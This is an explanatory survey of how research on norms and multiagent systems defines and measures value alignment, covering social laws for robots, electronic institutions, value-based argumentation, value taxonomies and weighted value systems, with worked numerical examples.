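# Value alignment as a measurable degree in research on norms and multiagent systems

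## Norms, values and software agents: the background

In research on multiagent systems, value alignment is the degree to which a set of rules promotes a value such as equality or security. Researchers usually express it as a number between −1 and 1. A number near 1 means the rules strongly promote the value, a number near −1 means they work against it, and 0 is neutral.

In this field, "value alignment" means how far a set of rules promotes a value such as equality. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, measure it in a simulated society of 200 agents (simple programs standing in for people), each starting with a random sum between 0 and 100. In every round the agents pay part of their wealth into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then shared out again. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The rules set the tax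 rates, the payouts, the chance of catching evaders and the size of the fine. With no taxes or fines, wealth stays where it was and the society scores 0.34 for equality. Montes and Sierra then used a search program to try many combinations of rules. Under the best rules it found, the average score after ten rounds was 0.95. The score is a rescaled Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). The best rules lowered the index from about 0.33 to under 0.03, so they are much better aligned with equality than having no taxes or fines.

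### Agents and norms

In this literature, an agent is a program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) gives the usual fuller definition, in which an agent also reacts to changes, pursues goals on its own initiative and interacts with other agents. The taxpayers above barely qualify as agents, because 190 of them always pay, ten always try not to, and none weighs the choice. Montes and Sierra kept them simple to concentrate on the rules. For decades, researchers mostly used the word "agent" for programs whose beliefs, goals and plans a programmer had written out. It now also covers systems built around a language model, whose behaviour comes largely from what the model learned in training (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, *Contemporary Agent Technology*, 2025).

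In a multiagent system, two or more agents share an environment, and the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do. Two robots that need to use the same corridor form such a system.

A norm is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, or changes what the action leads to, as a tax or a fine does. In *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) represent a norm as a condition, a role, an action and an operator, which is obligation, permission or prohibition. In their airport example, one candidate norm obliges all travellers to show a passport, and another permits everyone to cross the border freely. A country cannot adopt both, since free crossing means demanding nothing of travellers. The operators come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and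 let a program infer what an agent ought to do even where no rule states it outright. The norms in force together make up a norm system, which Montes and Sierra call a "normative system".

Some norms are regimented, meaning that the system makes it impossible to break them, as when a ticket barrier stays shut until the passenger pays. Where agents can break a norm, the system has to detect violations and sanction them. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues distinguish material sanctions, which cause the offender an immediate loss, from social sanctions, which damage its reputation and last longer. Reputation deters violations only if other agents can learn about it, so where they cannot, a fine is probably better. However, heavy fines make agents wary of entering into contracts at all.

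Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the limiting case of enforcement, in which the system detects every violation. That is nearly right, but an agent willing to pay the fine each time can still break the rule. They also assume regimentation in their own tax model, even though it includes ten tax evaders. The label makes sense if the norm is the whole mechanism, including the chance that an evader is not caught, since no agent can opt out of that mechanism.

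### Traffic laws for robots

Norms entered computing as a way to keep machines from interfering with each other. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a plan to fill a new building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program separately. Having one person program them all was unrealistic, because people would keep adding and removing robots. The robots could negotiate whenever two of them met, but in a busy building they might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a rule fixed in advance, like the one motorists follow, that every robot keeps to the right. They called such a rule a social law.

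They then proved what social laws can achieve on a square grid of n rows and n columns, where a robot moves one cell at a time. Their simplest law sends every robot along one fixed loop that passes through every cell. Robots never collide and each one reaches every destination, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need 9,999 moves to get to the cell just behind it. A second law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived earlier. It works only if robots can sense a neighbour one cell away and there are not too many of them for the size of the grid. A trip that would take n steps on an empty grid then takes at most about 3n.

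In the general case, Shoham and Tennenholtz judge a law by whether agents can move between certain important states, called focal states, which the designer picks. A law passes if every agent can plan a route from any focal state to any other that works whatever the other agents lawfully do. It can fail by being so loose that other agents can block the plan, or so strict that it forbids actions the plan needs. Finding a law that passes is in general NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the problem grows.

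### Electronic institutions

Social laws of this kind work because every programmer obeys them. The host of an online marketplace cannot count on that, because strangers write the agents and may send them in or withdraw them at any time. Researchers call such a marketplace an open system. From the 1990s onwards, a group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona built "electronic institutions" to govern open systems.

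Their model was the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes, which Noriega describes in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*. An auctioneer calls out falling prices for a box of fish until a buyer says "mine". The auction house checks beforehand that the buyer has credit, takes the money and pays the fishermen. A direct copy for software agents ran into small problems that the hall never had. For example, two programs with the same buying strategy would keep bidding at the same instant until the designers added a way to break ties.

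An electronic institution divides its business into scenes. A scene is a conversation with a fixed script, made up of a set of states and the messages that lead from one state to the next. The script addresses roles, such as buyer or auctioneer, and any agent that takes on the role must follow it. A network of passages connects the scenes and determines who may go where. d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, specify a simplified fish auction down to the last message:

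- One auctioneer and up to 100 buyers may enter, and the auctioneer cannot also be a buyer.
- The auctioneer offers a box at a starting price. If 200 milliseconds pass without a bid, the price drops by a set step, and if it reaches the seller's reserve price the auctioneer withdraws the box.
- When a buyer bids, the institution compares the price with the buyer's credit. With enough credit the buyer wins and the price comes off the account at once; with too little the bid is void and the bidding goes on.
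- Buyers cannot leave until the auction ends. After that, the passage to the exit opens only for those who have bought nothing, and the others have to go through the settlement scene.

In the full market, a buyer who bids beyond its credit also incurs a sanction and stays out until the accounting office restores the credit. Most of the rules, though, are regimented. Noriega explains that the institution attaches to each agent a program called a governor, which lets through only the messages that the script allows at that moment. The institution has no access to the agent's own program, and the agent decides when to speak, what to bid and which scene to join.

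The group built tools based on these ideas, including ISLANDER for specifying institutions and AMELI for running them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposed governance framework for AI safety, cites both as foundations. Noriega recognized early on that total enforcement has limits. It suits commerce, where the parties want certainty about who owes what, but a hospital's treatment protocol has to let physicians use their judgment in unforeseen cases. For such settings, Noriega's group wanted institutions where agents could break rules and be held accountable for it.

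### A field with a name

The field of normative multiagent systems took shape around a symposium in April 2005, and violable norms became its defining feature. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006), by the symposium's organisers, defines such a system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow explicitly represented norms, and in which the norm systems specify how far the agents may change those norms. On this view a norm is a soft constraint. Software specifications had tended to rule out illegal behaviour, so they did not cover what should happen when it occurred anyway.

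The organisers saw the field's main problem as how to make the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy. Efficiency and order were still the aims, as they had been for the robots, but ideas about where norms come from changed over the next few years. *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2008) reports that by a workshop in 2007, researchers were moving from a legal view, in which an authority lays norms down, to an interactionist one, in which norms grow out of agents' interactions. Much of the work on value alignment returned to norms set by an authority. Montes and Sierra, for instance, set aside norms that emerge as conventions and study only prescriptions that a designer or central authority issues.

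### Why values came in

A rule can coordinate agents perfectly and still be unjust. Shoham and Tennenholtz assumed that the same law binds every robot, but only to simplify the discussion. Without that assumption, a law that makes one owner's robots give way at every junction could pass their test, as long as those robots always got through eventually. Similarly, in the tax model, a society with no taxes has no conflicts to resolve but scores 0.34 for equality. At the airport, free crossing and passport checks are both workable, but the first promotes free movement and the second promotes safety, so a government choosing between them needs to know which value it prefers. Serramia and colleagues therefore add a value system, meaning a set of values with an order of importance, to the candidate norms and look for the norms that fit it best.

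Some researchers build the values into the agents, but this requires access to the agents' inner workings. Montes and Sierra point out that the host of a platform often has no such access because other people developed the agents. Fornara and colleagues include similar limits in their definition of an institution, which has no advance list of participants, no information about their goals and no control over how they decide. The host does control the rules, so this literature, unusually, treats alignment primarily as a property of norms. A society of selfish or even dishonest agents can therefore count as well aligned if its rules lead to good results.

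### States, transitions and paths

To work out the effects of rules, researchers need a model of how a society changes. They usually use a labelled transition system, which lists the states the society can be in (S), the actions available to its agents (A) and the possible transitions from one state to another (T). Each transition is a triple (s, a, s′), meaning that action a can take the system from state s to state s′. If there are several agents, a represents everything they do at that moment.

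Take two agents with ten coins between them and only two states, Even (five coins each) and Uneven (eight and two). In either state the agents can wait, and nothing changes. In Uneven the richer agent can share, which leads to Even. In Even one particular agent can grab three coins, which leads to Uneven. So T has four members:

(Even, wait, Even), (Uneven, wait, Uneven), (Uneven, share, Even), (Even, grab, Uneven).

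A path is a chain of transitions from a starting state, for instance Uneven, share, Even, grab, Uneven. A norm against grabbing changes which paths are possible and where they end. If the norm is regimented, the grab transition from Even to Uneven disappears, and a society that reaches Even stays there. If a sanction instead always makes the grabber hand the coins back, the transition remains but leads from Even to Even. Montes and Sierra score the end states, and the average score is the degree of alignment.

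A Markov decision process extends this picture by giving, for every state and action, a reward and the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. A learning agent looks for a policy, a way of choosing its action in each state, that earns the most reward over time.

### What a value is, and what it judges

Montes and Sierra take their idea of a value from the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values dates from 1992. Schwartz describes values as beliefs about desirable goals or ways of behaving, which hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and events. They help people meet biological needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups alive. The theory names ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and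 universalism. Schwartz places equality under universalism. Some values support each other and others conflict, so pursuing one can damage another. Montes and Sierra adopt this general account but not the list. They stress that an abstract value becomes a concrete goal in each setting, so equality means redistributing wealth in a tax system and splitting the chores evenly at home. The designer chooses the goal without input from the agents.

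Montes and Sierra take the consequentialist position that a norm supports a value only if its outcomes are good by that value's standard, so one has to simulate the society to find out. They contrast this with the work of Serramia and colleagues, which they call implicitly deontological, after the ethical theories that judge an act by the kind of act it is. In that work, the designer states at the outset which values each norm promotes. For example, an obligation to show a passport counts as promoting safety without a simulation to check whether it makes anyone safer.

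The deontological label comes from Montes and Sierra and fits loosely, because Serramia and colleagues describe a norm's goal as promoting or demoting a value, which a strict deontologist would hardly do. The two approaches still differ in practice. Judging by outcomes requires a trustworthy model of the society, and for an actual border nobody may have one. Judging by the kind of act requires only the designer's opinion of each norm, but the calculation will not reveal whether that opinion is mistaken.

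## Values in argumentation and agent planning

Serramia and colleagues leave it to the designer to decide which values a norm promotes. The idea that an act or a rule "promotes" a value came into computer science from the study of legal argument. Both parties to a lawsuit may argue soundly, but the judge still has to choose between them. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that in such cases the parties appeal to different values, and the judge looks to the values the legal system seeks to protect. In the early 1990s, researchers in AI and law proposed that when precedents conflict, a court should follow the one that serves the preferred purpose. Bench-Capon formalized the idea in 2003 in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*.

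Bench-Capon's everyday example is taxation. Some people want higher taxes to promote equality, and others want lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side may accept that the other's policy would work and that equality and enterprise are both good. They disagree only about which matters more, and more facts would not settle that.

### Arguments, attacks and audiences

Bench-Capon started from the abstract argumentation framework, which the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, and it leaves out the arguments' content.

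Dung's definitions identify sets of arguments that a reasonable person could hold together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and if an outside argument attacks a member, some member must attack that argument in return. A preferred extension is a set that meets both conditions and is not contained in a larger set that also meets them. If a framework contains only two arguments and they attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and the framework provides no reason to choose between them.

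A value-based argumentation framework adds a set of values, assigns one value to each argument, and adds a set of audiences. An audience is a ranking of the values, so two people who rank them alike belong to the same audience. For a given audience:

A defeats B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack between two arguments with the same value always counts as a defeat. To find what an audience should accept, one deletes the attacks that fail for that audience and looks for a preferred extension of the framework that remains.

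### Taking another person's insulin

Bench-Capon tries the method on a case that legal philosophers had debated. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that was not his fault. He rushes to the house of Carla, also a diabetic, finds that she is out, goes in and uses some of her insulin. Four arguments bear on whether he may do so and whether he owes her anything:

- *Necessity* (value: life). Hal may take the insulin, because people may use someone else's property to save their own lives.
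- *Ownership* (value: property). It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. This attacks Necessity.
- *Compensation* (value: property). If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. This attacks Ownership.
- *Poverty* (value: life). Nobody should die for being poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he could not pay, and payment cannot be a condition. This attacks Compensation.

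Nothing attacks Poverty, so every audience accepts it. For an audience that ranks life first, Poverty defeats Compensation, which leaves Ownership undefeated. Ownership attacks Necessity, but the attack fails because property ranks below life. This audience therefore accepts both Ownership and Necessity, meaning that Hal infringes Carla's rights but may do so anyway. For an audience that ranks property first, Poverty's attack on Compensation fails. Compensation then defeats Ownership, and the audience accepts Necessity because Ownership was its only attacker.

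| Audience | Accepts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Life above property | Necessity, Ownership, Poverty | Hal may take the insulin and need not pay |
| Property above life | Necessity, Compensation, Poverty | Hal may take the insulin but must pay |
| No ranking | Ownership, Poverty | Hal may not take the insulin |

Without a ranking, every attack succeeds, and Poverty, an argument meant to help Hal, sinks the case for taking the insulin at all.

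Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if every audience accepts it, as both audiences here accept Necessity. The phrase is a little strong, since a new argument can change the result. If someone objects that Hal is endangering Carla's life, that objection also rests on life, so it defeats Necessity for the audience that ranks life first. Only people who rank property above life can still let Hal take the insulin, because for them Compensation defeats the objection, since Carla's life is not in danger if Hal pays her properly. If Hal has checked that Carla has plenty of insulin, though, the objection fails for every audience. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that all audiences must rank highest, because people may choose their priorities but not the facts.

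Computing which arguments an audience accepts is usually easy. If every cycle of attacks includes arguments with different values, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, and a program can find it in time proportional to the number of attacks. Checking whether all audiences agree can take much longer, because n values have n! possible rankings, but many disputes involve only two values.

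### Labels on transitions

Bench-Capon's framework needs someone to supply the arguments. In *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon derive them from a model of the situation. The model is a transition system, and each transition has a label for every value: + if it promotes the value, – if it demotes it and = if it is neutral. In the society with ten coins, sharing would get a + for equality, grabbing would get a – and waiting would get an =.

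An argument for acting follows a fixed pattern. It describes the present circumstances R and recommends an action A because A leads to a new situation S, S achieves a goal G, and achieving G promotes a value V. A negative version recommends an action because it avoids a state that would demote V. Anyone who disagrees can work through 17 critical questions. Some are factual, such as whether R is true and whether A leads to S. Others concern alternative ways of promoting V, side effects on other values, and whether V is a legitimate value. One is whether the other agents will do their part. Each weak point found this way yields an argument that attacks the original, and all the arguments go into a value-based framework.

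Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply this to Hal and Carla, with states that record whether each of them has insulin, has money and is alive. The values are life and freedom, and people lose freedom when they run out of money. The ranking lists each person's life and freedom separately. An impartial audience puts life above freedom and treats the two people alike. On that ranking, Hal should take Carla's insulin unless neither has money, because then Carla could not replace it and would die. Hal must compensate Carla only if he has money and she has none. If both have money, he may compensate her or not.

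But Hal does not know whether Carla has money. If he can pay, he should take the insulin and compensate her, since that is acceptable whether or not she has money. If he cannot, taking the insulin may kill her, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon call it excusable but not morally correct. They also distinguish self-interest from selfishness. A self-interested Hal puts his own life before Carla's and his own freedom before hers, but any life before any freedom, so he still pays when she has no money. A selfish Hal prefers his own freedom to her life and keeps the money.

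In this model, the common good is the sum of what is good for each person. For simplicity, Atkinson and Bench-Capon leave out goods that belong to the group as a whole, such as equality. Montes and Sierra's tax model measures equality, so this simplification excludes a large part of what later work on norms studies.

### When to break a norm

Atkinson and Bench-Capon adopt the moral philosopher R. M. Hare's view that people think hard about a difficult case and then condense the answer into a principle for later use. If norms come from reasoning about values, the same reasoning should reveal when a norm no longer serves those values. For example, bollards at a park entrance keep vehicles out to protect visitors, but they also keep out the ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. Because the norm is regimented, nobody can make an exception.

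An agent's ranking of values can determine both whether it breaks a norm and how. British law requires motorists to keep left, which promotes both safety and progress. Suppose a parked vehicle blocks the left lane. A driver who obeys the law has to stop, which demotes progress, or hit the vehicle, which demotes safety as well. Moving to the right while another car approaches risks a head-on collision unless the other driver stops, and mounting the pavement puts pedestrians at risk. If the road ahead is clear, moving to the right demotes neither value. A driver who ranks safety above progress will therefore wait for oncoming traffic to pass and then break the law by using the right-hand lane, not the pavement.

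If promoting a higher-ranked value were enough to justify violating a norm, a reckless driver who ranks progress above safety could justify pulling out in front of oncoming cars. The ranking itself must therefore be acceptable. Researchers in this tradition have suggested inferring acceptable rankings from court decisions, and even from fables and parables, which are told to children partly to teach them which values should take priority. This helps only where a society's decisions are reasonably consistent, and even then several rankings may fit those decisions equally well.

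### Arguing about what a value means

A ranking of values is of little use if people disagree about what promotes each value. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, give the example of buying a house downtown, where one buyer thinks living there promotes fun and another thinks it demotes fun because of the noise and lack of parking. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's scheme lets a critic deny that a goal promotes a value, but van der Weide and colleagues object that it provides no way to discuss what the value consists of.

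One approach treats a value as an ordering of outcomes from worse to better by one standard. The ordering must be transitive, so if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Some outcomes may be incomparable. An abstract value such as comfort breaks down into more concrete ones, such as size and quiet, until each depends on something observable, like floor area. Links between the levels record whether more of one value tends to mean more or less of another.

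Suppose a buyer for whom fun means being near the centre is choosing between two houses of 50 square metres, one downtown for $200,000 and one in a suburb for $150,000. The buyer can argue that the downtown house is more central, that a central location makes a house more fun, and that the downtown house is therefore more fun. Someone for whom fun means being close to nature will reject the second step. The buyer also wants to keep costs down, which is an argument for the suburban house. A slightly adapted value-based argumentation framework then determines which argument prevails. All these inferences are presumptive, meaning they hold unless someone raises a good enough objection.

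*CAVA* (McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to orderings that change with circumstances. In its example, a garden sprinkler serves two values, keeping the garden watered and saving water, and normally puts watering first. A context, such as particular weather, can add or remove preferences. If two contexts conflict and one is a more specific version of the other, the more specific one takes precedence.

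### Choosing a meal

In *No Pizza for You*, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues have a belief-desire-intention agent choose among its plans according to the user's values. The programmer of such an agent writes one or more plans for each goal, and normally also decides how the agent chooses among them, for instance by the order of the plans in a file. The paper's example is a care robot that orders and serves a meal, with four values to consider: the user's desire, health, wealth and sustainability.

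The programmer annotates each plan with its effect on each value. Eating pizza, for example, takes 5 points off health. Each value v has a fixed target T(v) and a current level S(v), which falls over time if nobody does anything to promote it. It also has a salience, a weight that depends on the goal at hand. A standard solver then looks for the combination of plans that makes this sum as small as possible:

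Σ salience(v) × max(T(v) − S(v), 0)²

Here S(v) is the level after the meal. A value that has reached its target adds nothing to the sum, and squaring makes large shortfalls count much more than small ones. The user's priorities therefore shift from day to day, unlike the fixed ranking that defines one of Bench-Capon's audiences.

In one of the paper's situations, all four values have the same salience and a target of 100, and the user starts at 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. The frozen meal adds 10 to desire, 10 to health and 15 to sustainability and costs 7 in wealth. It leaves shortfalls of 40, 27 and 65 in health, wealth and sustainability, so the sum is 1,600 + 729 + 4,225 = 6,554. The same arithmetic for the other meals gives:

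| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Pizza from a local shop | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The formula Cranefield and colleagues give ranks the frozen meal first and the local pizza third, but they report that their solver chose the pizza. Either the formula or the reported run probably contains a mistake. Two of their other results make more sense. The solver picks the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything else.

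The discrepancy is a problem for a method meant to be easy for people to follow. Cranefield and colleagues expect values to make an agent's decisions easier to explain, but they leave producing the explanations to future work, so a user who received the pizza would have to redo the sums to notice the error.

### Reasons without amounts

The point scores in the meal example are unusual in this literature, and a programmer has to make them up. Most of the other methods record only whether something promotes a value. A tax that lowers the Gini index from 0.33 to 0.32 gets the same + for equality as one that lowers it to 0.03. Rankings of values also ignore degree. If safety always outranks progress, a driver should never leave home, however small the risk and however long the delay. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) replaces the labels with a number for how much better one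 state is than another, and it lists value-based argumentation among the work closest to its own. Serramia and colleagues score how far each norm promotes each value.

An advantage of arguments is that people can dispute them one step at a time. Carla can deny that Hal's life was in danger, claim that she had no insulin to spare, or put property above life, and in each case one can work out which conclusions change. Montes and Sierra's best tax rules score 0.95 for equality. A taxpayer who thinks those rules unfair can question the simulation or the choice of the Gini index, but the score comes with no argument for preferring equality to, say, the freedom to keep one's earnings.

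## Ways of representing a value in a computer model

A program needs a representation of equality to calculate how far a tax rule promotes it. Researchers have used a bare label, a preference between pairs of states, a score for a single state and a score for an action. The society with ten coins, where sharing leads from Uneven (eight and two) to Even (five each), illustrates how these differ.

| Equality as | What the model records about sharing | Who supplies it |
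|---|---|---|
| A label | Sharing promotes equality | The designer, action by action or norm by norm |
| A preference between states | Even is better than Uneven by 0.75 | Each agent, through a formula of its own |
| A semantics function | Uneven scores 0.4 and Even scores 1 | The designer, with one formula for everybody |
| A judgement of actions | For example, 0.8 for sharing and 0 for not sharing | The policymaker, for each action and its circumstances |

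### Four versions of equality

In *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, Osman (2025) observes that AI researchers have usually specified values by labels alone. Labels are enough for Bench-Capon's method, but a program that has only the word "equality" cannot work out whether an unfamiliar rule promotes equality.

Sierra and colleagues attach each preference between states to a particular agent, on a scale from −1 to 1, so two agents can hold different versions of equality. They offer four formulas for equality. One takes the gap between the two agents' holdings as a fraction of the larger holding, and gives sharing a score of 0.75 for both. Another, for people who want equality only if they lose nothing by it, gives sharing 0.6 for the poorer agent and −0.375 for the richer one.

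The other two formulas are odd versions of equality. One is meant to favour personal gain only when equality does not fall, yet it gives 0.49 to an agent who takes three coins in Even. The other counts only the agent's own gain. Sierra and colleagues tried the formulas on a repeated game with three possible tax rules. When one player always made the same move, the formula based on the gap ranked a tax that rises with winnings above a flat tax and no tax. Neither tax ever did better than no tax under the formula based on personal gain.

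Preferences between pairs of states do not show how equal any one state is. The definition also does not require the preferences to be consistent, so an agent could prefer B to A, C to B and A to C.

A semantics function avoids such circles by giving each state its own score. Montes and Sierra's score for equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index. In Uneven, G is 0.3, so the score is 0.4. Unless the description of a state includes its history, the score ignores how the state came about. The society reaches Even and scores 1 whether the poorer agent steals three coins or the richer agent shares them. A score of 0 is supposed to be neutral, but a two-agent society in which one agent owns all ten coins scores 0, because G cannot exceed 0.5 with two agents.

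Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, judge actions directly and represent a value as a pair of functions. One scores how praiseworthy it is to perform an action in given circumstances, and the other how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. The two scores for an action may not both be positive or both be negative. Using two scores distinguishes generosity from duty. Sharing one's coins, which is generous, might get 0.8 for performing and 0 for skipping, while returning coins taken by mistake, which is a duty, might get 0 and −1.

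These functions score actions rather than their results. Sharing one coin and sharing three get the same score unless the policymaker lists them as separate actions. If an agent with two coins gives one to an agent who has more, the gap between them grows, so the policymaker has to write "has more coins than the other" into the circumstances.

### Two measures of the same value

Even people who agree that equality means equal incomes still have to pick a formula to measure it. Osman mentions the Gini index, the Palma ratio and the Theil index among many others. The Palma ratio divides the total income of the richest tenth by that of the poorest 40 per cent. Suppose two firms each pay ten people a total of 100 coins. Firm A pays five people 5 coins each and five people 15 each, while Firm B pays nine people 8 coins each and one person 28. Firm A is more unequal by the Gini index (0.25 against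 0.18), but Firm B is more unequal by the Palma ratio (0.875 against 0.75).

| | Firm A | Firm B | More equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.25 | 0.18 | Firm B |
| Palma ratio | 15/20 = 0.75 | 28/32 = 0.875 | Firm A |

A lower score on either measure means more equality. The Gini index adds up the gaps between all pairs of people. In Firm A, 25 pairs are 10 coins apart, a total of 250, and in Firm B, nine pairs are 20 coins apart, a total of 180. The Palma ratio ignores the five people in the middle, so Firm B's one high earner has more effect on the result. A pay rule that turned Firm A into Firm B would therefore promote equality as measured by the Gini index and demote it as measured by the Palma ratio.

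The choice of formula for equality probably mattered little for Montes and Sierra's best tax rules, because those rules left everyone with nearly the same wealth, and standard measures agree when wealth is perfectly equal. The choice matters more when rules can only partly achieve equality, or when equality competes with another value. Osman argues that the formula should come from the people concerned, and is working with doctors in Barcelona to learn one from their judgements.

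### Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy

A model can also include several meanings of the same value. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2023) illustrates this with uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. A group of single mothers took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. That meaning did not suit a group supporting older people, who mostly ask for help and do not volunteer, so in that group fairness meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

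Like van der Weide and colleagues, Osman and d'Inverno break a general value down into more specific ones, in a branching diagram they call a taxonomy. Most nodes are labels, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". The others are properties, which are conditions a program can check, and they can appear only at the ends of branches. A label can have more than one parent. For example, "equal treatment" falls under both "social justice" and "equality". A program cannot use any labels that have no property yet. A property can concern an action, such as nobody lying, as well as an outcome, so the taxonomy can also include values that do not depend on results.

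Each node in the taxonomy can have an importance. In the examples, this is a number from −1, for a value one opposes, to 1, for a value of the utmost importance. Different groups can use the same taxonomy with different numbers. The group supporting older people gives the give-and-take properties 0 and the even division of work 0.9.

A parent node's importance has to be a kind of average of its children's importance. Osman and d'Inverno derive this from three requirements: the order of the children doesn't matter, children of equal importance give the parent that same importance, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. They then choose the ordinary mean. The maximum would also meet the requirements, and it might suit someone who cares intensely about equal pay and not at all about rotas but still considers fairness vital.

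### Scoring fairness in a workplace

Suppose the staff of a firm give fair pay an importance of 0.8, equal rates for the same job 1, and the weekend rota 0.4. A program can fill in the rest:

- Fairness: 0.6
  - Fair pay: 0.8
    - Property: people in the same job get the same hourly rate: 1
    - Property: bonuses follow published criteria: 0.6
  - Fair workload: 0.4
    - Property: everyone works about the same number of weekends: 0.4

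The staff gave fair pay 0.8, so the bonus property gets 0.6, because the mean of 1 and 0.6 is 0.8. Fairness gets 0.6, the mean of 0.8 and 0.4.

The next step is to measure how far the firm satisfies each property, from 0 to 1. Say that nine jobs in ten have a single rate (0.9), half the bonuses follow the criteria (0.5), and one employee in four works close to the average number of weekends (0.25). Osman and d'Inverno multiply each property's importance by its satisfaction, add up the results and divide by the number of properties:

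(1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) / 3 = 1.3 / 3 ≈ 0.43

A firm that satisfied every property perfectly would score only 2/3, because the formula divides by the number of properties, 3, and not by their total importance, 2. If the staff cared half as much about every property, the example firm would score 0.22 for the same conduct. Dividing by total importance instead gives 0.65 in both cases and 1 for a perfect firm. This seems better for comparing firms. The original formula makes sense if the score should also reflect how much people care.

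The calculation does not use the labels in the upper part of the diagram. Osman and d'Inverno accept that a machine may need only the properties, but keep the labels because these help people discuss what a value means and revise it.

The paper's worked example scores a uHelp community on two properties. The give-and-take property has importance 1 and satisfaction 0.5, and the even division of work has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (0.5 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.475. The community's taxonomy also contains a property with importance 0, which the calculation leaves out. Including it would cut the score to 0.32. The paper describes removing such properties as an optional step that makes the diagram easier to read, but here it changes the result.

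The give-and-take property has a more serious problem. In words, it says that members should not ask for more help than they offer, but its formula requires the number of requests divided by the number of offers to be greater than 1, and satisfaction rises with that ratio. A member who asks ten times and offers twice therefore counts as fair, while one who does the reverse counts as unfair. The fraction is presumably upside down. In this approach the community agrees on the labels and engineers write the properties, so the people whose value it is might never see the mistake.

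### Rankings and weights

Most decisions involve several values, and a value system records which of them matter more. In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) report that three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona all ranked justice first, then avoiding harm, then respecting patients' autonomy, and last beneficence (preventing harm and providing benefits).

In their 2023 paper, Serramia and colleagues use a ranking of values, in which two values may tie but every pair must be comparable. A partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, can be easier for people to provide, but Serramia and colleagues avoid it because a program would have to make arbitrary assumptions about the unranked pairs.

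A ranking does not record how much more one value matters than another. To add up gains and losses across values, a program has to turn the ranks into numbers. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal way to do this, and require only that a higher rank gets a larger number and that tied values get the same one. In their example method, the lowest value gets 1, and each higher one gets the sum of everything below it plus 1. The doctors' values would get 8, 4, 2 and 1, so justice would outweigh the other three together. Numbering them 4, 3, 2 and 1 meets the same requirements, but then avoiding harm and autonomy together outweigh justice.

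Weights supply the missing amounts. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver with two values, efficiency and sustainability, and two possible routes. The scores are negative because they stand for time and fuel used:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
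|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route is quicker, but the driver chooses the highway because it saves so much fuel. If the driver ranked efficiency first and used sustainability only to break ties, they would choose the city route.

The weights mean little without the units, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out. Calling one value "twice as important" as another makes sense only for a particular pair of scales. If one measured time in units a tenth as long, the efficiency scores would be −18 and −21. With the same weights, the totals would be −38 for the city and −43.2 for the highway, so the driver would take the city route.

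Adding up weights in this way also makes it hard to express an absolute priority. A doctor may believe that no cost saving could justify overriding a patient's refusal, but with fixed weights a large enough saving always outweighs the refusal, unless the scales have limits. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model also rules out negative weights, so it cannot represent people who want to demote a value.

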